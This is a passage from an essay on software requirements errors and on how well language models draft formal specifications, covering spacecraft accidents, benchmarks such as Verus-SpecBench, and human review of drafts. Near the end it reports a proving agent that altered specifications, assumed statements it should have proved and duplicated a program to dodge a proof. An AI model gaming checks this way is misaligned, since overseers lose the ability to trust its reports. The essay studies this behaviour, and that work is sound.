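Lutz (1993), in *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*, used a scheme of the latter kind to classify 87 errors in the Voyager spacecraft's software and 122 in Galileo's, all of which could have had significant or catastrophic effects. In about half of them, the software performed an existing function wrongly. Lutz traced most of the non-interface errors to a failure to recognise or understand the requirements, and nearly half of these failures involved requirements that nobody had written down. Errors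 that did not affect safety came more often from the design phase.

Engineers found the Voyager and Galileo errors during integration and system testing, after earlier checks had removed many simpler mistakes, so the share involving requirements is probably higher than it would be among all errors. *Persistent Software Errors*, a 1981 paper by Robert Glass, found that errors that survive until late are mostly ones where programmers left out logic that the problem needed.

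### Cost of repair

Even if requirements errors are a minority, they could matter more because they cost more to fix. In a much-copied chart from Boehm's 1981 book, fixing a requirements error costs about 40 times as much during acceptance testing as during the requirements phase. In another chart from the book, costs on large projects rise 100-fold before delivery.

*Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) traced nearly every citation for the claim that delayed issues cost more to fix back to Boehm's book or related work. One NASA paper listed nine sources for the claim, but only Boehm's contained data from real projects. Four of the others were made-up examples.

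Menzies and colleagues then looked for the effect in 171 projects from 2006 to 2014, whose developers had logged their time and defects in detail. For errors that arose in the requirements phase, the median times to fix a defect included these:

| Phase in which developers fixed the error | Median time |
|---|---|
| Requirements review | 13 minutes |
| Design inspection | 9 minutes |
| Unit testing | 10 minutes |
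| Integration testing | 33 minutes |
| System testing | 24 minutes |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The only significant increase in the whole dataset was threefold, for errors that arose in planning and survived until unit testing.

Most of the projects were small, with a median of six people and about two months, and many produced banking or e-commerce software. All of them used a development process from the institute that employed two of the paper's authors. More importantly, the data stop at delivery. Toshiba and IBM have reported that on large projects a defect costs more than 100 times as much to fix after delivery as early on, although neither published its data. Perry and Stieg mention that AT&T's internal costs agreed with Boehm's. In their survey, 30 percent of the faults that developers blamed on missing requirements took more than five days to fix,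 compared with 22 percent of all design and coding faults.

So the steep rise may still hold for large systems and systems already in use, but it isn't a general law. Even thorough early work can't find every requirement. Lutz and Mikulski (2004), in *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems*, note that engineers keep discovering requirements for spacecraft and similar systems after deployment.

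### Share of serious accidents

The UK Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace safety, analysed 34 incidents involving industrial control systems. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* lists the primary causes:

| Primary cause | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
| Inadequate specification | 44% |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% |
| Design and implementation | 15% |
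| Operation and maintenance | 15% |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% |

Specification was the largest cause, about three times as common as design and implementation, but it accounted for less than half of the incidents (15 of 34, or 44 percent). The sample is small, and it is old because HSE's *Out of control* (2003) kept the analysis from its 1995 edition. The cases may not be typical, since the booklet uses them to teach engineers how to prevent such failures.

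*Control*, a chapter of the industrial accidents book *What Went Wrong?*, gives a simple example of an inadequate specification. A factory had an alarm that sounded if the pressure in its water supply fell, so that people could arrange another supply for firefighting. When someone shut off the water by mistake, the pressure trapped in the pipe stayed high and the alarm never sounded. The alarm measured pressure correctly, but its designers wanted to know whether water was available.

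Prokop, in *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*, analysed 55 incidents from 1962 to 2023, nine tenths of them in aerospace. In 40 percent, the problem was missing code, a category that includes missing requirements. Only 16 percent were traditional programming errors, such as typos or two processes interfering with each other. None of the incidents came from a compiler, a programming language or an operating system.

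These are judgements made with hindsight. To decide whether code was missing, Prokop's team asked whether adding some code could have averted the incident, but added code could also have averted some incidents caused by ordinary programming mistakes. Experts can also classify the same accident differently. In 1996 the Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and exploded about 40 seconds into its first flight sequence, after a number in its guidance software overflowed. Prokop counts this as a traditional programming error, but Leveson, in *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents*, attributes it to errors of specification and design.

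The accident figures also leave out every error that testing caught, which may explain much of the difference from AT&T's figures. Suppose a project starts with 80 coding errors and 20 requirements errors. Tests based on the written requirements might catch 95 percent of the coding errors but only half of the requirements errors, since it is hard to test for a requirement that nobody wrote down. That would leave four coding errors and ten requirements errors, raising the share of requirements errors from 20 percent at the start to 71 percent of those that reach users. If testing has this effect, proofs have fewer errors left to remove from heavily tested software than from other software.

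### Mars Polar Lander

In January 1999 NASA launched Mars Polar Lander, which was supposed to descend to the surface on its engines and land on three legs. The software had to stop the engines within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or the lander might overturn. A magnetic sensor in each leg gave a signal when the leg touched the ground. NASA lost the lander during its arrival at Mars, and nobody knows for certain why, but Leveson describes the likeliest sequence:

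1. The legs unfolded during the descent, and this produced a brief false signal from the sensors.
2. The software treated the signal as a touchdown.
3. At an altitude of 40 metres, the software began to use the sensor data and shut down the engines.
4. The lander fell and hit the ground at 22 metres per second, or about 80 kilometres per hour.

Engineers knew that the sensors gave false signals when the legs unfolded. But the software requirements did not describe this behaviour, so the software's designers did not allow for it. In simplified form, the rule they implemented and the intent were:

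```
Rule:
    altitude ≤ 40 m  and  a leg sensor has signalled
        →  engines off within 50 ms

Intent during the final descent:
    lander on the ground     →  engines off within 50 ms
    lander above the ground  →  engines on
```

The software did what the rule required, so a proof that it met the rule would have succeeded. A proof that it met the intent would have needed another assumption, because software cannot observe the ground directly:

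```
a leg sensor has signalled  →  the lander is on the ground
```

This assumption is false, and anyone who knew how the sensors behaved could have seen that by reading it. The proof checker couldn't detect the error because it had no information about the sensors. So formalising the intent would have helped only if someone who knew the sensors had reviewed the assumption. That is far from certain, since Lutz found that safety-related interface faults came overwhelmingly from poor communication between development teams and others, not within teams.

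It is less clear whether the software met all of its written requirements. They also required it to protect against a premature touchdown signal, but did not mention the legs unfolding. To formalise this, someone would have had to define "premature". If it meant any signal above 40 metres, the software broke the requirement and a proof attempt would have failed. If it meant only false signals after the software began using the sensor data, the proof could have succeeded and the lander would still have crashed.

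### What a proof would have caught

Leveson studied four other spacecraft accidents from the same period, and a proof would have helped to very different degrees:

| Accident | What went wrong | Would a proof have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ariane 5 | A number overflowed in software reused from Ariane 4 | Yes, if the proof allowed for Ariane 5's flight |
| Mars Climate Orbiter | A ground software file gave thruster data in English instead of metric units | Only if the specification included units |
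| Titan IV/Milstar | An engineer entered a wrong constant, which set the roll measurements to zero | Only if someone specified and checked the permitted values |
| SOHO | Operators made errors in changing the ground software and procedures, and in carrying out manoeuvres | Mostly not |

Verification might not have prevented the Ariane 5 accident. Without preconditions, a proof that the software never overflows would have failed, exposing the error. But the engineers who wrote the software for Ariane 4 might have added a precondition that limited the number to values possible on that rocket, and the proof would then have been valid only for Ariane 4. Because the number depends on how the rocket flies, an engineer would still have had to check whether the precondition held for Ariane 5.

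The Milstar satellite was lost because of a wrong constant, not a mistake in the program's logic. The program could have been proven to handle every constant as specified and still have failed this way. Prokop attributes 16 percent of the 55 incidents to stored data like this and another 11 percent to operator commands. A useful specification for these cases would require the software to reject unsafe data and commands, and people would have to say which ones are unsafe.

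A proof can sometimes reveal missing code even when nobody anticipated the situation that requires it. Prokop mentions the F-22 fighter, whose software failed in 2007 when the aircraft crossed the international date line on its first deployment. Prokop doubts that anyone would have written a requirement about the date line in advance. But a formal specification that required correct navigation at every longitude from −180 to 180 degrees would have covered the crossing without mentioning it. Trying to prove the code correct would have drawn attention to the point where the longitude jumps from one end of the range to the other.

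This kind of generality helps only with quantities the specification already includes. A navigation specification has to include longitude, but someone could write a specification for landing a spacecraft without mentioning that its legs unfold.

Perry and Stieg offer a rough estimate of how much formal specification might have helped on an ordinary large system. They asked AT&T's developers to choose the best way to prevent each design or coding fault. The developers chose formal requirements or formal interface specifications for 16 percent of the faults, including many that took a long time to fix. For 24.5 percent, they chose informal walk-throughs of how the application's parts interact.

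## How well do AI systems turn plain language into specifications?

Somebody would have had to write the formal specifications that AT&T's developers had in mind, but a language model can now write a first version from a plain-language description. Many papers call this specification autoformalization, and a plainer term is specification drafting. The best models draft specifications well for many small, precisely described tasks. They also make mistakes that the verifier doesn't detect, and these are hard to count.

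### Scoring a draft without an answer key

A proof checker can score a proof, but no comparable tool can score a draft specification, because the only true standard is what the user meant. Researchers therefore use an expert's specification, another model's judgement, or a set of test cases as a substitute.

A verifier can compare a draft specification exactly with an expert's reference. If it can prove that the two accept the same behaviour, the draft is as good as the reference. But the reference may be wrong, as about half of those in CLEVER were, or it may resolve an ambiguity in the task differently from the draft. For example, Sosso and colleagues mention a task that requires dates in the form mm-dd-yyyy but doesn't say whether a single-digit month is acceptable.

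Wang and colleagues screened the 762 reference specifications in their VerusEval study for possible defects, reviewed 61 of them, and labelled 36 as probably defective. One reference, for a function that finds the smallest element of an array, didn't require the result to be in the array. Eleven drafts from five models did require it, so the comparison flagged all eleven. After Wang and colleagues repaired the reference, ten of the eleven drafts matched it.

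With methods that rely on proofs, a proof may also fail because the prover is too weak, even if the specification is right. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, asked six models to draft Rocq specifications for 164 short Python exercises. A draft passed if the prover could prove that it accepted every correct test case and could not prove that it accepted a wrong one. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, passed on 28 percent of the exercises. But when it tried to prove that the experts' specifications accepted all the correct cases, it succeeded for only 30 percent. The low score is therefore weak evidence about the quality of the drafts, though 36 of the 164 did fail to compile.

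A model can judge a draft with much less work by comparing it with the description. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) found that such judges make mistakes in both directions. On Dafny specifications, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected 20 percent of the faithful ones and missed a quarter of the mismatches created by altering the description. Amster and colleagues suspect that reading the description first biases the judge, so that if the request was to sort a list, the judge tends to read the specification as requiring sorting even when it doesn't.

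Their remedy is to have one model translate the specification back into English without seeing the original description, and a second model compare the translation with that description. In one case, the description asked for a function that removes the first element of an array, and the specification had the right form but the wrong positions. The translation was "all elements except the last one", which made the mistake obvious.

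This method raised the judge's accuracy, averaged over faithful and faulty specifications, from 80–84 percent to 88–93 percent, depending on the language. Around half of the gain came from telling the judge which rewordings are harmless and which mismatches to look for. When the judge also saw the specification, the advantage of back-translation nearly disappeared for the strongest judge.

Test cases are better evidence that a specification is wrong than that it is faithful. A specification that accepts a known wrong answer is definitely too weak, but passing every test doesn't establish that a specification is right. In VerusEval, 4,749 draft specifications passed every available test, but Verus could prove only 63 percent of them equivalent to the reference specification. Some of the rest were probably equivalent too, since Verus may have failed to find the proof.

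### Verus-SpecBench

Verus-SpecBench, which Agarwal and colleagues published in May 2026, makes the most thorough use of test cases. It contains 581 tasks from Codeforces, a programming contest site. For each task, an AI agent reads a problem description and writes a precondition and a postcondition in Verus, but doesn't have to solve the problem.

Verus specifications are logical statements, which a computer can't normally run. Agarwal and colleagues extended a Verus feature that translates many of them into ordinary Rust code. A condition such as "for all i from 0 to n" becomes a loop. For each test case, the evaluator first tries to prove with Verus that the specification accepts or rejects the case. If neither can be proved, the evaluator runs the translated code. A weak prover therefore distorts the score much less than it did in Yang and colleagues' study.

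The test cases fall into four groups:

| Test case | A faithful specification should | Average number per task |
|---|---|---|
| Valid input | Accept it | 80 |
| Invalid input | Reject it | 21 |
| Valid input with a right output | Accept it | 78 |
| Valid input with a wrong output | Reject it | 55 |

The contest's official tests supply only valid inputs and right outputs. Most of the invalid inputs and wrong outputs come from "hacks". After a contestant's program has passed the official tests, a rival may submit an input designed to break it. If the input violates the problem's rules, Codeforces rejects it, and the benchmark includes it as an invalid input. Otherwise Codeforces runs the contestant's program on it, and the site's checker decides whether the output is right. The benchmark therefore contains mistakes that contestants actually made and their rivals found, which are harder to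 invent than random errors.

Each agent had 75 minutes and $2.50 per task. It could try its draft on three sample cases, none of which tested whether the draft rejected anything. A draft succeeded only if it passed every case, including the hidden ones.

| Model | Passed all cases | Passed the cases that it should accept |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.8% | 82.4% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 57.8% | 76.6% |
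| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.1% | 58.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5% | 29.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24.3% | 31.8% |
| GLM-5.1 | 21.5% | 24.8% |

The gap between the columns is the share of drafts that accept everything they should but also accept something they shouldn't. For GPT-5.3-Codex, it is almost 19 points. The three open models at the bottom often failed because their drafts didn't compile.

Misunderstanding the problem doesn't explain most of Codex's failures to write correct specifications. Agarwal and colleagues asked it to solve 187 tasks in Python where its specification had been wrong and where they could test code reliably. It solved 153 of them, or 82 percent.

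Codex was also inconsistent. In each of three runs it succeeded on 56 to 58 percent of the tasks, but it succeeded on 75.6 percent at least once and on only 34.8 percent all three times. A model can retry a proof until one passes, but a user who gets three different specifications still has to work out which one is right.

Asking a model to choose doesn't fully solve this. When Codex judged its own drafts, it approved 26 percent (49 of 191) of those that compiled but failed a test, and rejected 8 percent of those that passed every test.

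### How the drafts fail

Agarwal and colleagues describe three recurring kinds of failure. One is leaving out something the description guarantees about the input. In one problem, the input is a list of n rectangles, and the description guarantees that at least n − 1 of them share a common point. Both Codex and Gemini checked the coordinates of each rectangle but omitted this guarantee. The omission doesn't make an incorrect program appear correct, but it does make a correct program impossible to prove, because the program relies on the guarantee.

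Accepting wrong outputs is more dangerous. Another problem gives a list of sticks and asks for four that form a rectangle with the smallest possible value of P²/S, where P is the perimeter and S the area. Codex's specification required the four sticks to come from the list and form a rectangle, but not to minimise P²/S. For one list it accepted sticks of lengths 9, 9, 15 and 15, which give about 17.1, although the list contained four sticks of length 1, which give 16. Codex had written a helper function that compares two rectangles by P²/S, but the postcondition never used it. Someone skimming the file could easily see the helper and assume that the specification required the smallest value.

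In the remaining kind of failure, the specification rejects correct outputs. For one problem, Gemini wrote a complicated postcondition about unions of intervals that ruled out correct answers. Claude Opus 4.6 passed the same task with a simpler column-by-column rule.

### When the model also writes the code

A model often drafts the specification and then writes code to meet it. *VerusEval* and a study from September 2026 both show that a model's success at writing the code is a poor sign of its success at writing the specification.

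Wang and colleagues tested the 7,081 specifications that came with verified code, checked them for emptiness, and compared them with the references. Only 42.3 percent passed all three checks. The true share of good specifications is probably higher, since more than half of the flagged ones were flagged only because a proof attempt failed. The systems whose code verified most often didn't reliably write better specifications. Verus verified 24 percentage points more of DeepSeek-Reasoner's work than of Llama 4 Maverick's, but there was no clear difference in how well their specifications matched the references.

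Qian, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation*, tested four models on 400 tasks in C, Java, Rust and Python. Each model had to work from its own specification. The researchers had broken each requirement into separate obligations by hand, and a solver checked whether the specification covered every one. On average, 71.0 percent of the programs verified, but only 44.1 percent verified against a specification that covered the whole requirement. So more than a third of the verified programs had specifications that did not fully cover the requirement.

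C was the hardest language. A C specification has to describe which parts of memory a function may use and change, as well as what it returns. Claude Sonnet 5, the best model overall, verified 73 of the 100 C programs, but only 30 of those had a complete specification. When given hand-written specifications, it verified 87 to 98 of the 100 programs in each language, so its ability to write code and proofs was not the main obstacle.

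Qian and colleagues tried two ways to improve the results. The first was to let the model repair its code using the verifier's error messages. Such repairs can't restore a requirement that the specification left out. For DeepSeek V3.2 on C, they raised the number of verified programs from 34 to 60, but the number with a complete specification only from 8 to 11.

The other change was to have the model list the individual requirements before drafting. This made the specifications more complete for every model in every language, but sometimes also harder to satisfy. Kimi K2.7 Code's count of verified Rust programs fell from 91 to 60. Ranking systems by how much of their code verifies may therefore favour those that write less demanding specifications.

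Existing code can also mislead a model. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,403 human-written C programs for contest problems. Of these programs, 903 gave wrong answers. Models drafted a specification from the problem description and a program, without being told whether the program was correct. A faithful specification should make verification fail for a wrong program. Some drafts let wrong programs pass, either because they were too weak to expose the bug or because they repeated the program's mistake. More elaborate prompts helped only partly. The risk of being misled by code is a good reason to draft the specification from the description before anyone writes the code.

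### Newer models and older judges

The clearest evidence that drafting improves with newer models comes from mathematics. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela et al., 2026) tested how well models translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. A translation counted as faithful if it compiled and two judges, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each gave it at least 9 out of 10.

An agent based on GPT-5.2, with tools for searching Lean's library and reading compiler errors, produced translations that compiled for 87.2 percent of the statements. The judges accepted its translations as faithful for only 57.7 percent of the statements. Human reviewers checked all 67 translations that compiled but were rejected by the judges, and agreed that 54 were wrong.

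One of the 54 was supposed to state that a set of square matrices contains the identity matrix if it is nonempty and closed under products and inverses. Lean's library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets every condition in the translation but doesn't contain the identity. Lean still accepted the statement as well-formed, though it can't be proved.

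Giving GPT-5.2 access to compiler errors nearly tripled the number of faithful translations, but it also increased the number of unfaithful ones that compiled from 9 to 76. Without any tools, the model produced 54 translations that compiled, of which 45 counted as faithful. With access to compiler errors, it produced 203 that compiled, of which 127 counted as faithful. When the agent had compiler feedback, 83 percent of the translations it finished in one or two steps were faithful, compared with 12 percent of those that took 19 or more.

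Zhang and colleagues then gave the task to two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, without tools. GPT-5.2, now the only judge, accepted each model's translations of 83 percent of the statements, compared with 21 percent for its own translations under the same conditions.

Even that probably understates how good the newer models were. Of the 54 translations by the two models that compiled but that GPT-5.2 rejected, a review by Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol found only 4 real translation errors. Most of the others were the judge's mistakes. This is what one should expect when drafts improve and the judge doesn't. Let e be the share of compiling drafts that are wrong, f the share of good drafts that the judge rejects, and m the share of wrong drafts that it accepts. The share of rejections that point to a real error is then

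```
e(1 − m) / (e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f)
```

Suppose f and m are both 10 percent. If 30 percent of the drafts are wrong, 79 percent of the rejections are justified. If only 1 percent of the drafts are wrong, 8 percent of the rejections are justified, so a person who investigates every rejection will mostly find false alarms.

The 83 percent may overstate how well AI systems translate. The textbooks are public, so the newer models may have seen the statements in training. Nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted, and Claude Opus 5.5 helped to review its own work.

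For software, the evidence of improvement is older. In Yang and colleagues' study, GPT-4o passed 4 percent of the exercises and GPT-5 passed 15 percent, with the same prover. That study used models from late 2025 or earlier, and VerusEval used even older ones, including GPT-4o. Verus-SpecBench tested models from early 2026. Qian and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 5, which is closer to the current generation, but none of these studies tested GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. Today's best models would therefore probably score higher, though nobody has measured by how much.

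### From functions to systems

All of these tasks involve a single function or statement. *SysMoBench* (2025) covers systems in which many things happen at once, such as operating-system kernels and databases spread over several servers. The AI system receives the code of a real system and must write a formal model of its behavior, along with the properties it should satisfy. It writes these in TLA+, a language that companies such as Microsoft and Oracle use to describe and check such systems. The simplest task is to model a spinlock, a lock that a waiting program checks repeatedly until it is free.

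AI systems score near 100 percent on syntax in this benchmark, but only about 46 percent on conformance, which measures whether the formal model behaves like the real code. A formal model can have correct syntax and still not match the code. For example, when asked to model a program that implements Raft, a well-known protocol for keeping copies of data consistent across servers, an AI system reproduced the published protocol instead of modeling how the program behaves.

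The result looks convincing because the published protocol sensibly describes what such a program should do. But programs often depart from the protocols they implement, for speed or by mistake. Checking the published version again would only confirm what people already know about Raft and would miss any bug the programmers introduced.

Here the models were supposed to describe the code, but one described the textbook instead. Some models made the opposite mistake with the C programs, describing the faulty code instead of the requirement. In both cases, the models had two conflicting sources and followed the wrong one without reporting the conflict.

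### What contest problems leave out

Contest problems are unusually well specified. Their descriptions give the range of every input and define what counts as a right answer, because thousands of people will compete to solve them. An ordinary request to a programmer is closer to "remove duplicates", which leaves much of the intent unstated. Contest scores therefore measure how well models translate a precise description, but not how well they notice that a description is incomplete.

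Contests also have rivals who look for mistakes. Without their hacks, GPT-5.3-Codex would have appeared to succeed on about 77 percent of the tasks instead of 58 percent. A company that asks a model to draft a specification for its billing system has no such collection of wrong answers, so the model's success rate would appear closer to 77 percent.

Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that specifications for real software with many files may expose further weaknesses. Their benchmark leaves out problems with decimal numbers because Verus doesn't support reasoning about them. The benchmark's tasks also have no stored data that changes between calls.

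Ordinary software could be easier to specify in some ways. Many everyday functions are simpler than a contest problem, and Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 90 percent of the easiest tasks but only 50 percent of the hardest. The agents also could not ask anyone when a description was unclear, whereas a model working for a company could ask the person who wants the software.

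## Is approving a drafted specification as good as writing one?

The person who wants the software can write the formal specification, or let a model draft it and decide whether to accept the draft. Someone writing the specification has to think of the cases, starting from the intent, whereas someone approving a draft starts from its text and has to notice what is missing.

The common-elements specification shows how writing a rule differs from approving one. Anyone who writes a rule for the shared elements of two lists has to ask which elements belong in the result, and the answer, "all the shared ones and no others", leads almost directly to the two-way rule. The experts who reviewed GPT-4's version read that every element of the result is in both lists and that the result contains no repeats. Both statements are true of the right answer, so the experts had no false line to notice.

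The same thing can happen with any specification that consists of a list of conditions C₁, …, Cₙ. It accepts the input-output pairs that meet all of them. With R_I for the pairs that the intent allows and R_F for those that the specification allows:

```
R_F = C₁ ∩ C₂ ∩ … ∩ Cₙ

If R_I ⊆ Cᵢ for every i, then R_I ⊆ R_F
```

An approver who asks whether each condition holds for every right answer is checking that R_I ⊆ Cᵢ. If every condition passes, the specification isn't too strong, but it can still be too weak. Checking the conditions one at a time won't reveal that. The approver has to think of wrong answers that would meet all the conditions together, such as an empty list.

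### Arguments for writing and for approving

Besides making people think of the cases, writing the specification by hand makes it more independent of the code. If one model drafts the specification and writes the code, the same misreading of the request can end up in both, and the proof will still succeed. A person is less likely to make the same mistake as the model, so a mistake in either the specification or the code will often make the proof fail.

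Approving a specification takes less time than writing one, and it requires people to read a formal language but not to write it. *A Beginner’s Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, by Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor, teaches mathematicians to read Lean statements and recommends leaving most of the writing to language models.

People also make mistakes when they write specifications themselves. In most of CLEVER's flawed reference specifications, the author expressed the requirement incorrectly in Lean, and a model that writes Lean well could prevent many such errors. Models can also draft specifications for code that would otherwise have none. Lahiri reports that postconditions written by language models caught one in eight of the hundreds of bugs collected from large Java projects.

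Many arrangements fall between writing a specification and approving a drafted one. A person can write the few statements that matter most and leave the supporting definitions to a model. A person and a model can each write a specification and then compare them. A person can also direct a drafting agent closely, or approve examples of what the program should do without reading any formulas.

### Can people read formal statements?

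Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes how a system behaves over time, using operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman and co-authors (2022) studied how well learners and researchers understand LTL. Over two years they ran three written surveys and one round in which participants thought aloud. Participants translated formulas into English and English into formulas, and decided whether sequences of events satisfied a formula.

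Translating English into formulas, which is the author's job, was the most common source of errors. One typical mistake is to leave out "always". For the train described earlier:

```
Written:    brake on → motor off
Intended:   always (brake on → motor off)
```

In LTL, the written version applies only to the first moment. If the brake comes on a second later, the motor may keep running.

This result favours approval, because people made fewer errors reading specifications than writing them. But someone who believes that "always" is implied will also accept a model's draft that omits it.

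In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) gave people a task closer to approving a specification. The specifications were written in signal temporal logic, which can also express time limits and numerical quantities. The 62 participants, some of whom already knew formal methods, saw sets of constraints for an agent in a capture-the-flag game on a grid and judged whether the constraints would keep the agent safe and let it complete its task.

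On average, participants judged 45 percent of the specifications correctly, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. They tended to call specifications valid, so they did better on valid ones than on invalid ones. They were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right, and those who knew formal methods were especially prone to overconfidence. Asking approvers how sure they are may therefore reveal little about whether they are right.

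The participants were judging somebody else's game, which may be harder than judging a specification for software they want themselves. The specifications also weren't drafted by a modern language model, so the study doesn't show whether people trust such drafts too much. Despite these limits, a tendency to say yes is a serious weakness in someone approving a specification.

How much damage it does depends on the quality of the drafts. Suppose that a share e of the drafts is faulty, and that the approver accepts all the good drafts and a share m of the faulty ones. The share of approved specifications that are faulty is then

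```
e·m / (e·m + 1 − e)
```

Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on about 22 percent of the contest problems in Verus-SpecBench. If an approver caught half of the faulty specifications, about 12 percent of the approved ones would be faulty. On the hardest problems, where Gemini failed half the time, 33 percent would be. Both rates are lower than the error rate of CLEVER's human writers (about 50 percent), although the tasks were different. So a mediocre approver with a good drafting model may do better than an unaided writer.

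This calculation may be too optimistic because it keeps m fixed as the drafts improve. Better models probably make fewer obvious mistakes, so the remaining ones would be harder to spot. A direct test would give the same tasks to a group of authors and a group of approvers and count the faults that remain, which neither experiment did.

### Approving examples instead of formulas

TiCoder, a system that Lahiri helped develop, asks people about examples. It works roughly like this:

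1. The developer describes a function in plain language.
2. A language model writes several candidate programs and several candidate tests, each consisting of an input and a proposed output.
3. The system prefers tests on which the candidate programs disagree.
4. The developer answers "yes", "no" or "undefined" to each test.
5. The system uses the answers to discard programs and rank the rest.

For the request "Find the shared elements from two lists", one test has the inputs [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] and the expected output [2, 2]. If the developer answers "no", that establishes that the result shouldn't contain repeats, and TiCoder drops the programs that keep them. The developer may not have thought about repeats before seeing the test.

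The reason for looking for disagreement is that an answer then eliminates more programs. Suppose there are N candidates and k of them pass a test. "Yes" leaves k programs and "no" leaves N − k. If each candidate is equally likely to be the right one, the expected number left is

```
(k² + (N − k)²) / N
```

With ten candidates, a test that splits them evenly leaves five. A test that nine pass leaves 8.2 on average, and one that all ten pass eliminates none.

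In a controlled study, 15 professional developers correctly evaluated 40 percent of AI-written code without TiCoder and 84 percent with it. Their mental effort was also significantly lower with TiCoder, and most preferred using it. Lahiri calls the study small-scale, and it used benchmark problems. It also measured whether people could judge code, and a handful of approved examples falls far short of a specification that covers every input.

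The method works only if the candidate programs differ. If they all implement "remove duplicates" as keeping one copy of each number, no test will distinguish them, and the developer may never learn that the phrase has another reading.

A similar approach could work for formal drafts. A solver would look for an input where the draft accepts two different outputs, and the user would say whether both are acceptable. For the one-way rule, the solver might show [4, 5] and an empty list. Most people would notice that the empty list is wrong, even if they couldn't read the rule.

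### AlphaProof Code

Google DeepMind used approval on a much larger scale in its work on libsignal, the reference implementation of the Signal messaging protocol. The AlphaProof Code system of Chaudhuri and colleagues has three main parts: an agent that writes Lean specifications under human guidance, a formal model of the machine instructions of AArch64 (the processor type in most phones), and a team of autonomous agents that writes the proofs.

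Ganglani (2026) reports in *DeepMind AlphaProof Code* that researchers used a mix of models to translate Signal's security goals into Lean, and that human experts reviewed every specification before proving began. A gatekeeping step then accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel had checked it against the approved specification, so the proving agents couldn't succeed by weakening what they had to prove.

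The theorems cover the protocol's PQXDH handshake, in which two devices agree on their first secret keys, and its Triple Ratchet, which then keeps replacing the keys as messages go back and forth. The properties include authentication, secrecy of the handshake, forward secrecy (stealing today's keys doesn't reveal earlier messages) and post-compromise security (the conversation becomes secret again after a theft).

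Approving a formal version of these properties requires expertise. To define post-compromise security, for example, somebody has to decide which keys the attacker may steal, what the attacker may do afterwards, and how many messages may pass before secrecy returns. A definition can be named "post-compromise security" but allow too long a delay before secrecy returns.

The proofs also depend on what the researchers chose to cover. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) explains that they verified a small command-line program linked with libsignal, which sets up one-to-one sessions and exchanges messages. They excluded key generation, although predictable keys would undermine everything else. Some of the proofs rely on assumptions about the underlying cryptographic operations and cover only attackers without quantum computers. A separate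 proof, in a more abstract model of cryptography, covers the handshake's secrecy against a future quantum attacker. Ganglani adds that nobody checked for crashes or memory leaks, or verified the whole Signal app.

The verification took four weeks, and DeepMind credits nine main researchers, as Newzroom dot Africa's *AI agents produced machine-checked proofs that Signal's encryption code meets its security* (2026) reports. The agents flagged about 1 percent of the codebase for human review. (The paper gives the length of the proofs as about 6.5 million lines, while the summary of DeepMind's announcement, by Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini*, gives it as over three million. The difference matters little, since nobody has to read them.)

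People do have to trust about 26,000 lines of specifications and machine model, equal to 0.4 percent of the length of the proofs. Reading those lines carefully at 100 an hour would take 260 hours, or about 29 hours each if the nine researchers split the work.

To test the system, the researchers restored two old bugs in isolated builds, and the agents proved that each version violated a security theorem. So the specification rules out at least these two real mistakes. This is better evidence than the experts' approval alone, but the researchers knew about the bugs in advance, and two bugs are a small sample.

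The researchers were also unusually well placed to approve a drafted specification. They could guide the drafting agent as well as judge its output, and academics had published a formal analysis of the protocol's design in 2016, so the security goals weren't new. A company that wants its billing system verified probably has neither the experts nor a formal account of what the system should do.

### What practitioners report

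In *Are we formal proofs yet?*, Spiwack (2026) describes writing almost all the specifications for a small SAT solver in Rocq and having an agent write nearly all the code and every proof. A SAT solver determines whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. This is easy to specify, but the proof also needed an invariant about 50 lines long, and Spiwack, whose doctoral work involved proofs about programs, forgot parts of it.

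The agent's failed proof attempts exposed the omissions, and its counterexamples helped Spiwack correct them. This safeguard works better for invariants than for postconditions. A proof fails if an invariant omits something the rest of the proof needs, but it usually gets easier if a postcondition omits something.

Spiwack also had to act as an approver, because the agent sometimes altered the specifications or assumed statements it was supposed to prove. Once it duplicated the whole program to avoid proving that a change was correct. One proof file grew to more than 7,000 lines, and changes to important statements were easy to miss among all the updated proofs. Spiwack had to read the code too, because the specifications didn't cover things like speed. The project went much faster than writing the program and its proof by hand, but Spiwack would probably have finished sooner by writing only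 the program.

Ioannidis, Swamy and colleagues (2026), in *Proofs Promptly*, are more positive about having an expert approve specifications instead of writing them. Their agents wrote thousands of lines of machine-checked code, including verified data structures for a standard library. The expert described each problem in plain language, reviewed the agents' draft specifications, and occasionally supplied a key invariant. They conclude that this gives an expert unprecedented leverage, though they call their account anecdotal. Some of their agents also inferred specifications from existing unverified code. Reviewers have to check these especially carefully, because they may reproduce faults in the code.

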